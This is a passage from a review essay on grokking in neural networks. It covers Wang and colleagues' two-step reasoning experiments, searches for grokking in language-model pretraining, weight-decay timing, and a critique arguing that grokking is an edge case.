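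The second reason can only apply to training after pretraining. Pretraining starts from random embeddings, so something else must prevent or hide the delay there. The amount of data is a likely explanation, because a model trained on most texts only once has no small, fixed training set to fit first. If so, a language model trained from random weights should grok when it makes many passes over a limited set of facts.

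### Reasoning over memorized facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities through 200 relations. The training set also contained some of the two-step facts that follow from these, such as the birth year of a person's wife. The network had to answer questions about the remaining two-step facts without writing down the intermediate step.

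Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. By then, the network had made about 23 passes over the data, by a simple count, and its accuracy on unseen two-step questions had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes.

The timing relative to weight decay is similar to that on modular addition. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e in 100,000 steps, assuming a constant learning rate. The network needed about seven such periods, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer needed about ten periods of 1,000 steps each. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger decay sped up generalization. These results extend the 1/(ηγ) time scale to a larger network and another task, but several explanations predict that time scale.

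Wang and colleagues favour circuit efficiency as the explanation. They replaced individual hidden states with those from a slightly different question to see which states affected the answer. In the final network, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the intermediate entity, which the upper layers use to look up the second fact. The intermediate entity was already present when the network had fitted the training data but did not yet generalise. The second lookup developed during the plateau.

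A network that memorizes has to store both the single facts and every two-step fact in its training set. With 7.2 two-step facts per single fact, it stores 8.2 items per single fact. The two-lookup solution needs at most two, one copy for each lookup. Raising the ratio of two-step to single facts means a memorizing network has to store more, and it did speed up generalization. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on unseen questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training data. Counting facts only roughly measures efficiency, though, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the weight norms of the two solutions.

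Wang and colleagues also claim that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size. When they added entities but kept the ratio of two-step facts to single facts at 9, the gap between the training and test curves, measured in passes over the data, hardly changed. But this ratio determines the fraction of possible two-step facts used in training. Each single fact can combine with about 19 others, so a ratio of 7.2 means training on about 38% of the two-step facts, and a ratio of 18 on about 95%. In most experiments on modular addition, the table has a fixed size, so the number of examples and the training fraction rise together. Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples while holding the fraction fixed, and their result is evidence against a threshold at a fixed number of examples. It does not contradict circuit efficiency, because adding entities at a fixed ratio increases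 the weight norm that both solutions need by the same factor.

The grokked network generalized only in part. Wang and colleagues excluded 5% of the single facts from all two-step training examples, and the network never learned to combine these facts, even after two million training steps. Nothing in training required it to store a second copy of them in its upper layers. When the upper and lower layers shared weights, the network did learn to combine these facts, but slowly.

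In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the benefits justify such long training. They used transformers with shared weights and similar data. The networks fitted their training answers after about 100,000 steps, but needed about a million to combine the held-out facts reliably. The researchers then added training questions that used each of these facts as both a first and a second step. Within 300,000 steps, the network answered correctly and through the same intermediate entity, so better data coverage could replace most of the extra training.

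Adding questions for the second step only still produced an accuracy curve that looked like grokking, but the network did not get the correct answers by recovering the intermediate entity. It was also worse at reasoning with new facts. A late rise in accuracy therefore does not show which solution a network has learned.

### What "after fitting" means in pretraining

In single-pass pretraining, the model predicts each batch of text before it learns from it, so the training loss already measures performance on unseen text. There is no separate point when the model has fitted its training set. Researchers looking for grokking here therefore have to redefine both fitting and generalizing.

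In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights. They counted a training text as memorized from the step when its loss became small and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly and tested it on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

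Li and colleagues found no single jump across all data. The model memorized different texts at different times, and it had to memorize many more texts before its scores rose on mathematics and code benchmarks than on benchmarks of common sense or specialist knowledge. They matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions. In the four pairs they show, all from mathematics, accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorized later. They call this "local" grokking.

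The evidence for a jump in benchmark performance is weak, because Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. Any group chosen this way will show a sharp rise at about that time. A low loss does not prove memorization either because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss can converge on texts the model has not yet read. Earlier work might have called this generalization. Their results do show that benchmark performance can improve while the loss on some training texts barely changes.

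Li and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of generalization. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a few of many subnetworks. As benchmark accuracy rose, different texts took more similar routes through these subnetworks. The correlation between accuracy and the difference in routes was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four domains. But these correlations were calculated from at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had started to rise, and almost any quantity with a steady trend would correlate strongly with accuracy over such a period.

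In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether Li and colleagues' results come from pretraining alone, and that there is no validation set. They created a validation set from pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A pair counts as "exposed" if either version of the phrase containing the difference appears word for word in the training text, and as "unexposed" otherwise. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and measured when accuracy on each group reached 80%.

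In the 60-million-weight model, exposed pairs reached the threshold first on five of the six suitable grammar tests, and the sixth showed no lag. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long, so split size does not explain the difference. Word frequency might explain it, since phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words. A pair also counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears late in the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model has learned to judge the pair correctly. The 80% accuracy threshold is far from a complete fit, so this is more a lag between easier and harder examples than grokking in the original sense.

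Muckatira and colleagues found that the vectors separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences spread over more dimensions after generalization. In Truong and colleagues' transformers, which were trained on arithmetic, the hidden representation became concentrated in fewer dimensions before the models generalized. The two measures are not the same, but a fall in dimension may not be a sign of generalization in all settings.

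Language models can also improve suddenly for another reason. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten random initializations per size. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when the model learned the attention patterns that the task required. This explanation requires neither an earlier memorizing solution nor a falling weight norm.

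### Predictions for larger models

None of these studies tests whether the weight norm, the logit scale or a change in the kernel predicts when a language model will generalize. As of October 2026, there is no known published test of this kind for models of practical size, although one may exist.

The nearest attempt is much smaller. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Khanh and Hoa, 2026) applied the norm-separation delay law to image classifiers. (Truong Xuan Khanh was also the first author of the clamp experiment.) Khanh and Hoa trained a network with about 288,000 weights on CIFAR-10 photographs to which they had added coloured borders, with one colour for each class. The border matched the right class 95% of the time, so the network could use it as a shortcut. On their theory, such shortcuts need larger weights, and weight decay eventually makes the network abandon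 them.

The predicted delay, inversely proportional to weight decay, did not appear. Khanh and Hoa attribute this to the norms of the two solutions not being cleanly separated. Their results also conflict with the more basic prediction that networks with weak decay keep relying on the shortcut. Accuracy on images without borders was highest with weak decay, at 58–69%, compared with 55–58% with intermediate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. Khanh and Hoa extend the theory to abilities that appear suddenly in large language models, but only as a hypothesis.

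*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) studies models closer to practical size. During extended fine-tuning on reasoning examples, benchmark performance recovered in models with four and eight billion weights, while a model with 1.7 billion gained little or became worse. This resembles late generalization, but the study tracks response length as a rough sign of progress rather than any of the quantities in the four explanations.

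### Is a rare phenomenon worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that researchers overrate explanations of this kind. They class grokking, along with two other well-known deep learning phenomena, as an edge case. In their view, it occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and elsewhere only when researchers greatly enlarge the initial weights. They conclude that grokking poses no problem for practitioners, and that an explanation covering only grokking has little value beyond solving a puzzle.

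They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd theory. In one grokking run, the number of weights that round to a prime number closely tracked test performance. The observation is true, but nobody could use it to train a better network. They contrast such "narrow ad hoc hypotheses" with broad theories that make predictions outside their original setting. They say grokking can still be useful as an extreme case for testing broad theories. Some may object that nobody can know in advance which theory will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate of a theory's usefulness is still better than a random one.

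These explanations' account of where grokking occurs needs some qualification, because Wang and colleagues' network grokked on a knowledge task without deliberately enlarged initial weights, though its facts were synthetic. But studies of pretraining have not shown the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing that originally defined grokking, so grokking remains rare in practice.

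Work on grokking has produced some tools that apply more generally. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves credit it with encouraging better progress measures and leading Prieto and colleagues to a more numerically stable softmax. But the progress measures for modular addition are less general, because they depend on knowing the algorithm the network eventually learns.

The theories also suggest avoiding unusually large initial weights and considering the learning rate and weight decay together when estimating training time. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* gives a procedure that uses measurements available at the moment of memorization to predict the delay, with a mean error of 34.6% over 60 seeds on small tasks. The procedure failed on CIFAR-10, so such advice is uncertain beyond those tasks. Tuning weight decay directly is safer for large models. *Weight Decay Improves Language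 Model Plasticity* (2026) tested different decay values in pretraining runs that included models with 1.5 billion weights. The value with the lowest pretraining loss was either the usual default of 0.1 or higher, depending on the training setup. That result is about the final loss and does not depend on any theory of grokking.

The controlled experiments are probably the strongest answer to Jeffares and van der Schaar. A count of prime-valued weights and a falling weight norm can both accompany generalization, and a plot of one training run cannot show whether either matters. The clamp experiment of Truong and colleagues and Truong's later temperature test could, because they changed the norm and the logits directly. The same design works for any quantity that researchers can control during training, but each setting needs its own training run. A run takes little compute for a network that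 adds numbers mod 59 and a great deal for a model with billions of weights.
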